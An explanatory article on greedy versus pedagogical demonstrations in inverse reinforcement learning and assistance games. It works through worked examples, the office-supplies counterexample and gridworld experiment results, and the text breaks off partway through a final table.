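# Pedagogical and greedy demonstrations: when a teacher gives up reward to be informative

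## Learning a reward function by watching someone act

Pedagogical and greedy demonstrations are two ways of showing a task to a learner that must infer what is worth achieving from the demonstration alone. A greedy demonstrator collects as much reward as it can. A pedagogical demonstrator chooses its actions partly or wholly for what the learner will infer from them, even if that means collecting less reward. The distinction is used in research on machines that learn from people, where the demonstrator is usually a person and the learner a robot or a program. It matters because the standard learning methods assume a greedy demonstrator, and a person who knows that a machine is watching may not act greedily.

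Machines learn from demonstrations because goals are hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward, so it needs a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but hard to write for scrambling an egg. A robot can instead watch a person scramble an egg, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the person's behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is nearly optimal. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality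 of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

### A small grid

A demonstrator moves around a grid three squares high and five wide. The squares are the *states*, and the *actions* are steps up, down, left and right. A blue square lies at the left end of the middle row and a gold square at the right end, and the episode ends as soon as an agent enters either one. The demonstrator starts in the middle row, one step from blue and three steps from gold. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly with some randomness.

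The reward function is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a square. Here there are two: φ_blue is 1 on the blue square and 0 elsewhere, and φ_gold does the same for gold. So

R(s) = θ_blue · φ_blue(s) + θ_gold · φ_gold(s).

The demonstrator knows the weights θ and the learner does not. If θ = (1, 0.9), blue is worth 1 and gold slightly less.

The *value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the reward it brings at once plus the reward that follows if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Later reward counts for less because each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor, 0.9 in this example. When θ = (1, 0), only blue gives a reward, and a step left from the starting square has value 1. Any other first step leaves the agent two steps from blue, so the agent reaches blue on its third move and that first step has value 0.9² = 0.81.

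### Updating a belief

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each action of the demonstrator as evidence about the reward function. The learner starts with a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible values of θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule: the new probability of θ is proportional to the old one times the probability of the observed action if θ were true. That requires a model of how θ produces actions. Ramachandran and Amir assumed a *noisily rational* demonstrator, who takes better actions more often but not always:

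P(a | s, θ) = exp(α·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(α·Q(s, b; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number α stands for the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At α = 0 the learner expects random steps; as α grows it expects the best action nearly every time.

Suppose the learner considers three reward functions, thinks them equally likely, sets α = 2, and sees the demonstrator step left onto blue.

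| θ (blue, gold) | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(up), Q(down) | P(left) | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.449 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.449 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.074 | 0.333 | 0.102 |

In the first row, P(left) is e² / (e² + 3e^1.62), or 7.39 / 22.55. Because the three starting probabilities are equal, each new belief is that row's P(left) divided by the sum of all three P(left) values, which is 0.730.

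One step has cut the probability of the "only gold matters" hypothesis from a third to a tenth, but it has left the odds between the other two unchanged. For a demonstrator standing next to blue, the four action values are the same whether gold is worth 0 or 0.9, because turning back to blue would still be the best choice from every neighbouring square. If the learner watched the same step a hundred times, the probability of "only gold matters" would fall to almost zero, and the other two hypotheses would each have a probability of about one half.

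Many experiments use a variant called maximum-entropy IRL. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a search for the distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts and is otherwise as random as possible. If actions have no random effects, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the method picks the reward weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable.

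### What makes a demonstration greedy

A demonstration is greedy if the demonstrator chooses its policy to maximise its own expected discounted reward during the demonstration, under the true θ, and ignores the effect on the learner's belief. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this as "demonstration by expert". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) calls a person who acts this way "solipsistic".

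A greedy demonstrator chooses its actions without considering the learner's belief. Computer scientists also use "greedy" for algorithms that take the best next step without looking ahead, but a greedy demonstrator may plan many moves ahead and accept a long stretch of poor rewards for a large one at the end. A noisily rational demonstrator is also greedy, because its lapses are accidental and not meant to inform.

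In the small grid, a greedy demonstrator with θ = (1, 0.9) steps left and stops. It would do the same if gold were worth 0 or −5.

### Many reward functions, one path

This difficulty has been known since the formal study of the subject began. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always has more than one member. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies are then equally good. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example with four states. The observed policy keeps returning to one state, from which the agent moves by chance either back to that state or to one of two others. The reward could be in any of these three states.

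Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does adding a bonus that the agent gains on entering a square and loses on leaving it. The ambiguity is a problem when reward functions imply the same behaviour on the demonstrated path but different behaviour elsewhere.

A more skilful demonstrator does not cure this, as a short calculation by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac makes plain. Let the demonstrator be perfectly rational and choose evenly among its optimal actions, of which there are k under θ and m under a rival θ′. It takes an action that is optimal under both. The likelihoods are 1/k and 1/m, so if the learner's earlier beliefs were b and b′, its belief in θ becomes

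m·b / (m·b + k·b′).

When k = m, the learner's belief does not change. In the paper's example, two players build one of two block shapes, and at one point the first shape allows one good placement while the second allows two. The formula then reduces to 2b / (1 + b). A learner that starts with a belief of 0.3 in the first shape ends at 0.46 after seeing the most informative move available to a greedy builder of that shape, so it still considers the wrong shape more likely.

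An optimal policy can fail to reveal large differences in reward even when the learner sees the whole policy, not only when the demonstrator takes one step and never goes near gold, as in the small grid. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) built a 16-by-16 grid in which the even rows are clearly better places to be than the odd rows, but the optimal policy does not reflect this. They generated expert data from that policy and gave it to an algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had published in 2004, which searches for a reward function by matching the expert's feature counts. The algorithm had a separate feature for every cell, so it could in principle have recovered the reward exactly, but the policy it produced did not distinguish between even and odd rows. Castro and colleagues then tried their own method, which also uses data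 from worse demonstrators, including one that sticks to the odd rows, and a ranking of the demonstrators' performance. It learned to avoid the odd rows, and its policies consistently scored at least 20 percent better.

That experiment is slight. The paper dates from 2011, when a conference rejected it, and Castro posted it eight years later with a preamble saying that he would not send it out for review in that form. But the underlying point does not depend on the experiment, because the paper also proves it with a small example. From one state, three actions lead to three different places, and the expert always takes the first. A reward of 1 for the first place and 0 for the other two fully explains this choice, however much the true rewards of the second and third differ. If something later blocked the first action, a learner with that estimate would have no reason to prefer one remaining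 place to the other, even if one were mildly disappointing and the other catastrophic.

Noise helps somewhat, since a demonstrator who makes mistakes makes large ones less often than small ones, and the frequencies carry information about how much worse one choice is than another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in a closely related model of noisy choice, the only ambiguity left is the harmless bonus that is collected and then given back, provided the learner knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities in every state, the discount factor and the way actions change the state. This is a strong condition, because a learner that has watched only a few paths doesn't know the choice probabilities in the squares the demonstrator avoided. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that even the remaining ambiguity can disappear if the same demonstrator acts under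 two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Both results take the demonstrator's behaviour as given, so they don't cover a demonstrator who acts differently to help the learner.

### Two players with one reward

Working out how a demonstrator *should* behave requires a model that includes both the demonstrator and the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced one called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which most later papers call an *assistance game*. The two players act in a shared world, each with its own set of actions. The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the demonstrator sees θ. From then on, both players observe the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_D, a_L; θ), which may depend on the demonstrator's action a_D as well as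 the learner's action a_L.

In plain IRL, a robot that learns from a person's morning routine that coffee is desirable could end up wanting coffee for itself. With a shared reward, it wants the person to get coffee. The shared reward also gives the demonstrator a reason to teach and the learner a reason to learn, so teaching doesn't have to be added as a separate goal.

Learning from demonstration is a special case with two phases. In the *learning phase*, the demonstrator acts and the learner watches (the general definition also lets the learner take turns). In the *deployment phase*, the learner acts alone on what it inferred and gets no further evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extending a result of Ramachandran and Amir, showed that the learner then does best by acting as if θ equaled its average under the learner's belief.

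*Regret* is the reward the learner would have collected in deployment if it had known θ, minus the reward it collects by acting on its estimate.

In the small grid, suppose the true weights are θ = (1, 0.9) and the learner holds the belief in the last column of the table. Its average weights are 0.90 for blue and 0.51 for gold. Deployment begins in the top right corner, directly above gold. The learner estimates that gold is worth 0.51 and that blue, five steps away, is worth 0.9⁴ × 0.90 = 0.59, so it walks to blue. This actually earns 0.656, while gold would have earned 0.9, so the regret is 0.244. All of this regret comes from what the learner inferred from a demonstration that was itself optimal.

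### Best responses and joint policies

In such a game, a *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward given a fixed policy for the other player. An *optimal joint policy* is the pair of policies that earns the most shared reward when both are chosen together.

In every optimal joint policy, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. The players share one reward, so if either could gain by deviating, the pair would earn more and the original joint policy would not have been optimal. But a pair of mutual best responses need not be optimal. Suppose the learner ignores the demonstration and always heads for blue. The demonstrator can then do no better than collect its own reward. If it does this by stepping onto blue under every θ it is likely to have, the learner loses nothing by ignoring the demonstration. Neither player can improve alone, but a pair that had agreed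 on a signal for gold might earn more.

In practice researchers mostly compute best responses, because the joint problem is too large. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a simplified game where each player moves once per round. Even with only ten possible values of θ and ten actions per player, it has 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 percent of the best pair's reward over the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible target structures. They fixed a model of the human builder and trained an assistant towards a best response to it. With that assistant,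 the simulated builder finished about 80 percent of a structure instead of 71 percent, and needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

If the demonstrator is greedy, the learner's best response is to infer θ from the demonstration, as IRL does, and then choose the actions that are best for its average estimate of θ. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a greedy demonstration is not always the demonstrator's best response to a learner that runs IRL.

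## The trade-off worked out exactly in a two-step game

The proof is a counterexample with one move for each player, small enough to solve by hand. The players make office supplies. The demonstrator goes first and has time for two items, so it can make two staples, one item of each kind, or two paperclips. With paperclips listed first, these batches are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The learner sees the batch and then makes 90 staples, 50 items of each kind, or 90 paperclips: (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so a batch of p paperclips and q staples earns

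θp + (1 − θ)q.

Only the demonstrator knows θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both players receive the total value of the two batches. The learner's mixed batch has 100 items, while its other batches have 90 each, and the result depends on those ten extra items.

### What the learner does with its belief

The learner's move ends the game, so it picks the batch with the highest expected value under its belief. That value is E[θ]·p + (1 − E[θ])·q, so only the mean of the belief matters. If one learner is sure that θ is 0.5 and another thinks θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, both will make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, even though the second knows that this cannot be the best batch. A learner makes only staples if E[θ] is below 4/9, only paperclips if it is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

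The mean of θ is also enough in longer deployment phases, as Ramachandran and Amir show in a short proof. The value of a fixed policy is the sum over all states of each state's reward times the discounted number of visits the policy is expected to make there. The number of visits doesn't depend on the rewards, so averaging the policy's value over possible reward functions gives the same number as computing its value once for the average reward function. This holds only if the learner gets no further evidence, since otherwise it might be worth trying something just to find out more. For the mean of θ to be enough, the reward must also be linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ², the learner would need the mean of θ².

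Acting on the single most probable θ can be much worse than acting on the mean. Suppose the learner assigns 60 percent probability to θ = 0.4 and 40 percent to θ = 1. If it acts on the most probable value, it will make 90 staples, which are worth 32.4 on average, whereas if it acts on the mean of 0.64, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 57.6.

### What the demonstrator has to keep track of

A demonstrator that wants to inform the learner has to predict how the learner will react. This kind of planning is very hard in general, because when two agents each see things the other does not, each may have to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. The running time of the general algorithms grows doubly exponentially.

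Assistance games avoid this because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a method from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis's *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), which replaces the players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator tells the learner what to do and gives the demonstrator a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. The players can carry out any plan the coordinator could make, and the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies they could follow, so the best achievable reward is the same. The coordinator is a single agent with one unknown, θ, and its belief about θ is the same as the learner's. It can plan optimally from its current belief without remembering how it arrived there. Some optimal joint policy therefore depends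 only on the state of the world and the learner's belief, plus θ for the demonstrator.

The coordinator's problem can still be large, because each of its moves specifies an action for every possible θ. With three batches and only eleven values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹¹, or 177,147, rules to choose from at the first step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the demonstrator's full knowledge of the game to plan faster.

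The demonstrator has little to track in the office-supplies game, because each of the three batches produces one belief in the learner, and the mean of that belief determines the learner's reply.

### The thresholds

A greedy demonstrator makes the batch that is worth most. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ, so it makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when θ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all three batches are worth 1. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the doctoral thesis that gives the full proof, breaks this tie by having the demonstrator make one of each. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is greedy therefore replies as follows.

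| Demonstrator makes | Learner infers | Mean of θ | Learner makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | θ is below 0.5 | 0.25 | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | θ is 0.5 | 0.5 | (50, 50) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | θ is above 0.5 | 0.75 | (90, 0) | 92θ |

The demonstrator is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips. The mixed batch is worth more than the staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, it is worth more than the paperclips when θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these thresholds, the demonstrator's best response is to make one of each, while a greedy demonstrator would do so only at θ = 0.5.

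When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and the mixed batch is worth 1, so the demonstrator gives up 0.02 by making one of each. This leads the learner to make its own mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples worth 45.9, which gains the pair 4.1.

The learner's replies remain optimal even if it discovers what the demonstrator is doing. After (0, 2) it would infer that θ lies below 41/92, with a mean of 0.223, and would still make staples. After (1, 1) it would infer that θ lies between the two thresholds, but the mean would still be 0.5, so its reply would not change. The new policies are therefore best responses to each other, and a literal learner in this game does as well as one that knows it is being taught.

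Averaged over all θ, total reward rises from 69 to about 69.27. The demonstrator departs from greedy behaviour for about 11 percent of the values of θ, and in those cases the pair gains 2.5 on average. The immediate sacrifice averages about 0.006 over all θ, and the later gain is about 47 times as large.

### Raising the stakes

Suppose now that the learner's output is multiplied by k, so that it makes 90k items of one kind or 50k of each. Its replies don't change, because k scales all its options equally. The demonstrator compares (2 + 90k)(1 − θ) with 1 + 50k, and the lower threshold becomes

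1 − (1 + 50k) / (2 + 90k).

The upper threshold is (1 + 50k) / (2 + 90k).

| k | Range of θ in which teaching pays | Share of all θ | Average gain over greedy demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.483 to 0.517 | 3.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.455 to 0.545 | 9.1% | 0.28% |
| 1 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 10.9% | 0.39% |
| 10 | 0.4446 to 0.5554 | 11.1% | 0.41% |
| very large | 4/9 to 5/9 | 11.1% | 0.41% |

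The same k can also stand for how much the demonstrator cares about the learner's later output. Any positive weight, even a hundredth of full weight, gives the demonstrator some reason to teach. This is because the reward it gives up by making one of each shrinks to zero as θ approaches 0.5, while the later benefit at that point is 5k.

Teaching never increases the total reward for values below 4/9 or above 5/9, however much is at stake. In those ranges, the learner does best by making 90 items of one kind, and a greedy demonstration already leads it to do so.

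### The rule for when teaching pays

Let g be the greedy action and a some other action. Write r for the demonstrator's immediate reward, b_g and b_a for the learner's beliefs after each action, and V(b; θ) for the discounted reward that the learner will really collect, under the true θ, if it acts on belief b. The demonstrator should prefer a to g when

r(g; θ) − r(a; θ) < V(b_a; θ) − V(b_g; θ).

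The left side is the immediate loss and the right side is the later gain from a better belief. In a longer demonstration, g and a are whole paths instead of single actions.

"Better" here means that acting on the belief earns more reward, and a belief can be closer to the truth without being better in that sense. At θ = 0.4, making one of each would lead the learner to estimate θ at 0.5, which is off by 0.1, while making two staples leads it to estimate 0.25, which is off by 0.15. The demonstrator should still make two staples. That earns 0.2 more during the demonstration and 4 more afterwards, because the learner then makes 90 staples worth 54 instead of a mixed batch worth 50.

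The rule also limits how much teaching can gain. No demonstration earns more immediate reward than a greedy one, and no learner can do better in deployment than one that knows θ. So the total gain from teaching can't exceed the learner's regret after a greedy demonstration. In the office-supplies game this regret averages 0.278 and teaching gains 0.272, or 98 percent of the possible improvement. The gain is small because greedy demonstration leaves very little regret in this game.

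### Testing the argument

The argument for the theorem has four premises:

1. The demonstrator shares the reward that the learner earns later.
2. The learner reads the demonstration as greedy and acts on its mean estimate.
3. For some θ, the greedy action leads the learner to a reply that is not the best one for that θ.
4. For some of those θ, another action leads to a better reply, and its immediate cost is smaller than the later gain.

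For any such θ, greedy demonstration is not a best response. The logic is sound, and the numbers above satisfy the last two premises. The weak point is how the learner interprets a batch of one each. A greedy demonstrator makes that batch only at θ = 0.5, which has probability zero when θ is uniform, and even then the other two batches are just as good. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't determine the learner's belief after (1, 1). If the learner took the batch as a mistake by someone who wanted staples, it would make 90 staples, and a demonstrator with θ = 0.49 would gain nothing by making one of each. An anonymous conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper complained that the proof was not mathematically sound, without saying why. This gap may have been the reason.

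Changing the demonstrator's mixed batch to 1.01 items of each kind closes this gap. A greedy demonstrator now chooses it whenever θ lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so the learner has a definite reason to reply with 50 of each, and at θ = 0.49 the demonstrator still does better by departing from greedy behaviour. The original game is also less fragile than it looks, because any interpretation of (1, 1) that treats paperclips and staples alike gives a mean θ of 0.5 and hence the same reply. This includes a learner that expects a noisily rational demonstrator, provided its confidence α in the demonstrator's skill is above about 0.34. At that level, it expects someone who cares only about staples to make two staples just 45 percent of the time. Below that level, the learner makes the mixed batch whatever the demonstrator does, so the demonstrator gains nothing by departing from greedy behaviour.

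The learner's starting belief matters too. Another reviewer found it strange to assume that both players know the distribution from which θ is drawn. Suppose θ is uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of from 0 to 1. After two staples, a learner that reads them as greedy has a mean estimate of 0.45 for θ and makes the mixed batch. It does the same after two paperclips. Since the demonstrator can't influence the learner, its best response is to be greedy, and the pair earns 51.1 on average. But greedy demonstration isn't part of the optimal joint policy here, because the pair would earn about 51.96 if they had agreed beforehand on the policies from the original game.

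Agreement can be valuable even when the demonstrator gives up no reward to inform the learner. In one example from the thesis, two equally likely reward functions differ only in whether lava is good or bad. The demonstration reveals nothing directly about lava, but the demonstrator can choose among several equally good paths. Later the learner has to choose between an area with lava and one without. If the demonstrator picks its path at random, the learner can only guess. If they agree that one path means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad", the learner always chooses correctly and the demonstrator loses no reward. The opposite code would work equally well if both used it, but a learner that used the opposite code from the demonstrator would choose wrongly every time.

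In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell put "solution" in air quotes when discussing assistance games. The model gives a score to any pair of strategies, but a designer can't choose the person's strategy, which depends on biology, training and upbringing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in the original paper that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the learner learn fast, which is hard to justify from the theorem alone. The theorem shows that such users would sometimes have a reason to do this if they knew how the learner would interpret their demonstrations, and experiments would be needed to find out whether people act on that reason.

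The theorem shows only that such games exist, not that the gain is usually worth having. In this game, teaching raises the average total by 0.4 percent. If the learner could make 60 of each kind instead of 50, teaching would be worthwhile for θ between 31/92 and 61/92, about a third of all values, and would raise the average total by 3.5 percent.

### When greedy demonstration is enough

A third reviewer asked whether the counterexample works only because the demonstrator and learner have different actions. In this game, it does. If the learner's mixed batch were 45 times the demonstrator's, it would contain 45 of each kind and would never be better than both alternatives. The learner would then need to know only whether θ is above or below 0.5, which a greedy demonstration already reveals. If instead the demonstrator had the learner's options, a greedy demonstrator would make the mixed batch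 whenever θ lay between 4/9 and 5/9, and the learner could copy that choice.

Copying works whenever the learner will face the same task as the demonstrator, from the same starting point and with the same abilities. The demonstrator earns as much reward as possible while demonstrating, and the learner earns as much as possible by repeating what it saw, so no other pair of policies can do better. More generally, greedy demonstration is optimal if it leaves the learner with no regret. It is a best response if the demonstrator cannot change the learner's behaviour, or if any change that helped the learner would lose the demonstrator more reward than the learner gained.

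Teaching can be worth the lost reward when the learner must act in situations where the greedy demonstration does not reveal the best action. This can happen because the players have different abilities, or because they have the same abilities but start from different places. In the gridworld that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for their simulations, both players move in the same four directions, but the learner begins its deployment phase in a random square.

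## The gridworld experiment: a detour through a second region of high reward

In the office-supplies game, the demonstrator gives up a small part of one batch to teach. In a gridworld, it has to walk to whatever it wants to show the learner, and it may collect little reward on the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid to measure how much a learner gains from an informative demonstration when the task is too large to solve by hand.

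Reward varies smoothly across the grid. Each feature is a radial basis function, which is highest at its centre and falls off with distance. A feature adds reward around its centre if its weight is positive and subtracts reward if its weight is negative. The learner knows where the centres are but not the weights θ, each of which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the grid and moves one square at a time. The learning phase takes half of the available steps. The learner then starts in a random square and acts alone for the other half.

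Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate an example map with two areas of high reward. A greedy demonstrator walks straight to the highest point and stays there until time runs out. The learner infers little from this path except where the highest reward is. A pedagogical demonstrator visits both areas, so the learner infers a reward map much closer to the true one. This matters in deployment because the learner may start near the area the greedy demonstrator never visited.

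### The rule behind the detour

Computing an exact best response would require planning over every belief the learner might come to hold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a shortcut that relies on the reward being linear in the features. The *feature counts* φ(τ) of a path τ are the totals of each feature over all the squares on the path. The path's total reward is φ(τ)·θ, so two paths with the same feature counts earn the same reward whatever the weights θ are.

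The learner in the experiment uses maximum-entropy IRL, so it too looks only at the feature counts. In symbols, its model of the demonstrator is

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(α·φ(τ)·θ),

where α again stands for its confidence in the demonstrator's skill, but now multiplies the reward of a whole path. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) gives the formula by which such a learner adjusts its estimate of θ, which depends on the difference between the feature counts it expects and the ones it observed.

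The demonstrator can work backwards from this. Let φ_θ be the average feature counts of a noisily rational demonstrator with the true weights. If a single path had exactly these counts, the true θ would fit the learner's observations perfectly. The rule therefore chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward the demonstrator collects. The second is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the path's feature counts and the target φ_θ. The parameter η sets the penalty's weight, so the demonstration is greedy when η = 0.

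A row of three squares is enough to show how the rule produces a detour. The demonstrator starts on the middle square, which gives no reward. Each step spent on the left square gives a reward of 1, and each step spent on the right square gives 0.8. The demonstrator has six steps and can use a step to stay in place. The features count the steps spent on the left and right squares, so the true weights are (1, 0.8). The learner sets α = 1.

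There are 239 possible paths. The most rewarding one goes left and stays there, but a noisily rational demonstrator takes it only about 6 percent of the time. On average, such a demonstrator spends 2.65 steps on the left, 1.49 on the right and 1.86 in the middle, so the target φ_θ is (2.65, 1.49). No single path can have fractional counts, so the rule selects one whose counts are close to the target without losing too much reward.

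| Path | Steps on left, right | Reward | Squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left throughout | 6, 0 | 6.0 | 13.46 |
| One step on the right, then left | 4, 1 | 4.8 | 2.07 |
| Two steps on the right, then left | 3, 2 | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Three steps on the right, then left | 2, 3 | 4.4 | 2.69 |

At η = 0.2, the greedy path scores 6 − 0.2 × 13.46 = 3.31, while the path with two steps on the right scores 4.6 − 0.2 × 0.38 = 4.52, and no other path scores higher. The greedy path scores highest only if η is below about 0.105. Between that value and about 0.118, the best path has one step on the right.

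After the greedy path, the learner's most probable weights are (1, −1), so it gives the second-best square, on the right, the lowest possible value. Under any weights, the learner expects a noisily rational demonstrator to spend at least a little time on the right. The observed count of zero is always below that expectation, so the learner keeps lowering the square's weight until it reaches the limit of −1. After the path with two steps on the right, the most probable weights are (1, 0.97), which overrates the right-hand square somewhat but is far closer to its true value of 0.8.

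### Results for 500 reward functions

The full experiment compared greedy demonstrations with demonstrations chosen by the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran it with 3 features and with 10. In each case they tested both kinds of demonstration on each of 500 random sets of weights.

The experiment used three measures, and lower is better on all of them. The main one was the learner's regret in deployment. The second was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, the two distributions were over the paths that a noisily rational agent would take under the true and the estimated weights. The third was the distance between the true and inferred reward maps.

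| Measure | Features | Greedy | Pedagogical | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Regret | 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 73% |
| KL divergence | 3 | 5.53 | 0.1 | 98% |
| KL divergence | 10 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 61% |
| Error in reward map | 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Error in reward map | 10 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The three measures were only weakly correlated, so the researchers analysed each one separately. The F statistic, which compares the variation due to the type of demonstration with the remaining variation, was above 962 for every measure, with p below .0001. These figures rule out chance, but in a simulation even a small difference can produce a low p-value if enough random weights are drawn. The sizes of the reductions are more informative. The reduction in regret is large, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't give the size of the grid or the number of steps, so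 it is hard to tell what share of the available reward a regret of 11.3 represents.

With ten features, the inferred reward map is only 13 percent more accurate after a pedagogical demonstration, but regret falls by almost three quarters. A learner can act well without an accurate map of the whole grid, as long as it knows which high-reward regions are worth going to from the places where it might start. It can badly misjudge how low the reward is in a region without losing anything, provided it stays out of that region.

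An earlier version of the paper described the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten features. The gap is larger with ten features only for regret, and only slightly (11.8, compared with 11.1 for three features). For the other two measures, the published analysis found a larger gap with three features, which the researchers took as a sign that three weights are easier to teach than ten. That interpretation makes sense, since the demonstrator has only one path to convey the weights, however many there are.

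### How much skill the learner should expect

The detour depends on the learner expecting some mistakes. If it expected perfect behaviour in the three-square row, the target φ_θ would be (6, 0). The greedy path matches this exactly, so the rule would not send the demonstrator to the right.

In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied α over several orders of magnitude and found that the learner's regret after a pedagogical demonstration was lowest at intermediate values. To show why, the table compares the average number of steps on the left and right squares when the right square is worth 0.8 and when it is worth nothing.

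| α | Right square worth 0.8 | Right square worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57, 1.57 | 1.57, 1.57 |
| 1 | 2.65, 1.49 | 3.85, 0.38 |
| 10 | 6.00, 0.00 | 6.00, 0.00 |

At α = 0 the learner expects a random walk whatever the rewards are, so nothing the demonstrator does can change its belief. At α = 10 it expects the demonstrator to go left almost every time under both reward functions, so the same path fits both. The learner expects clearly different behaviour under the two reward functions only at α = 1, where the demonstrator can pick a path that fits one better than the other.

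A high α can leave the demonstrator unable to change what the learner does. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a learner that expects perfect play and initially gives the person's intended shape a probability below one third will build the other shape, no matter which block the person places next.

Real noise in a demonstrator's behaviour can have a similar benefit. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various flaws and gave the learner a correct model of each flaw. In one five-by-five grid with holes in the ice, a rational demonstrator took a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted demonstrator that planned only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward when it was worth 1, which showed that it had value. The researchers also proved that in some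 problems a perfectly rational policy reveals nothing about the reward function, while a noisily rational one identifies it completely. This proof also assumes that the learner knows the probability of every action.

The learner needed the correct model of the demonstrator in those simulations. Chan and colleagues found that when it mistook a flawed demonstrator for a noisily rational one, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstration. The learner in the gridworld experiment also has the wrong model, since it treats a deliberate detour as noise. It still does well because the demonstrator knows how the learner will interpret the path and chooses the path accordingly.

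*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) derives the same formula by assuming that the demonstrator is perfect and the learner judges demonstrations only approximately. On that reading, an intermediate α describes a learner that allows for its own imprecision, rather than a demonstrator that makes mistakes.

### What a detour costs

The experiment measured only how well the learner did, so it doesn't show whether a detour is worth the reward the demonstrator gives up. This is easy to calculate in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The demonstrator starts in cell 5 and has 20 steps. After each step, an agent receives 1 if it is in cell 1, 0.8 if it is in cell 9, and nothing anywhere else. It can use a step to stay where it is.

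A greedy demonstrator reaches cell 1 on its fourth step and stays there, earning a total reward of 17. The best path that visits both cells spends one step in cell 9 and nine steps in cell 1, in either order, and earns 9.8. The detour lowers the total reward by 7.2. Seven more steps in cells with no reward account for 7 of this, and the other 0.2 is lost because a step in cell 9 earns that much less than a step in cell 1.

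Now suppose the detour teaches the learner what cell 9 is worth, and that after a greedy demonstration the learner would know only about cell 1. The learner starts deployment in a random cell and also has 20 steps.

| Learner starts in | Reward if it knows only cell 1 | Reward if it knows both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 0 to 6 | 16 to 20 | the same | 0 |
| Cell 7 | 15 | 15.2 | 0.2 |
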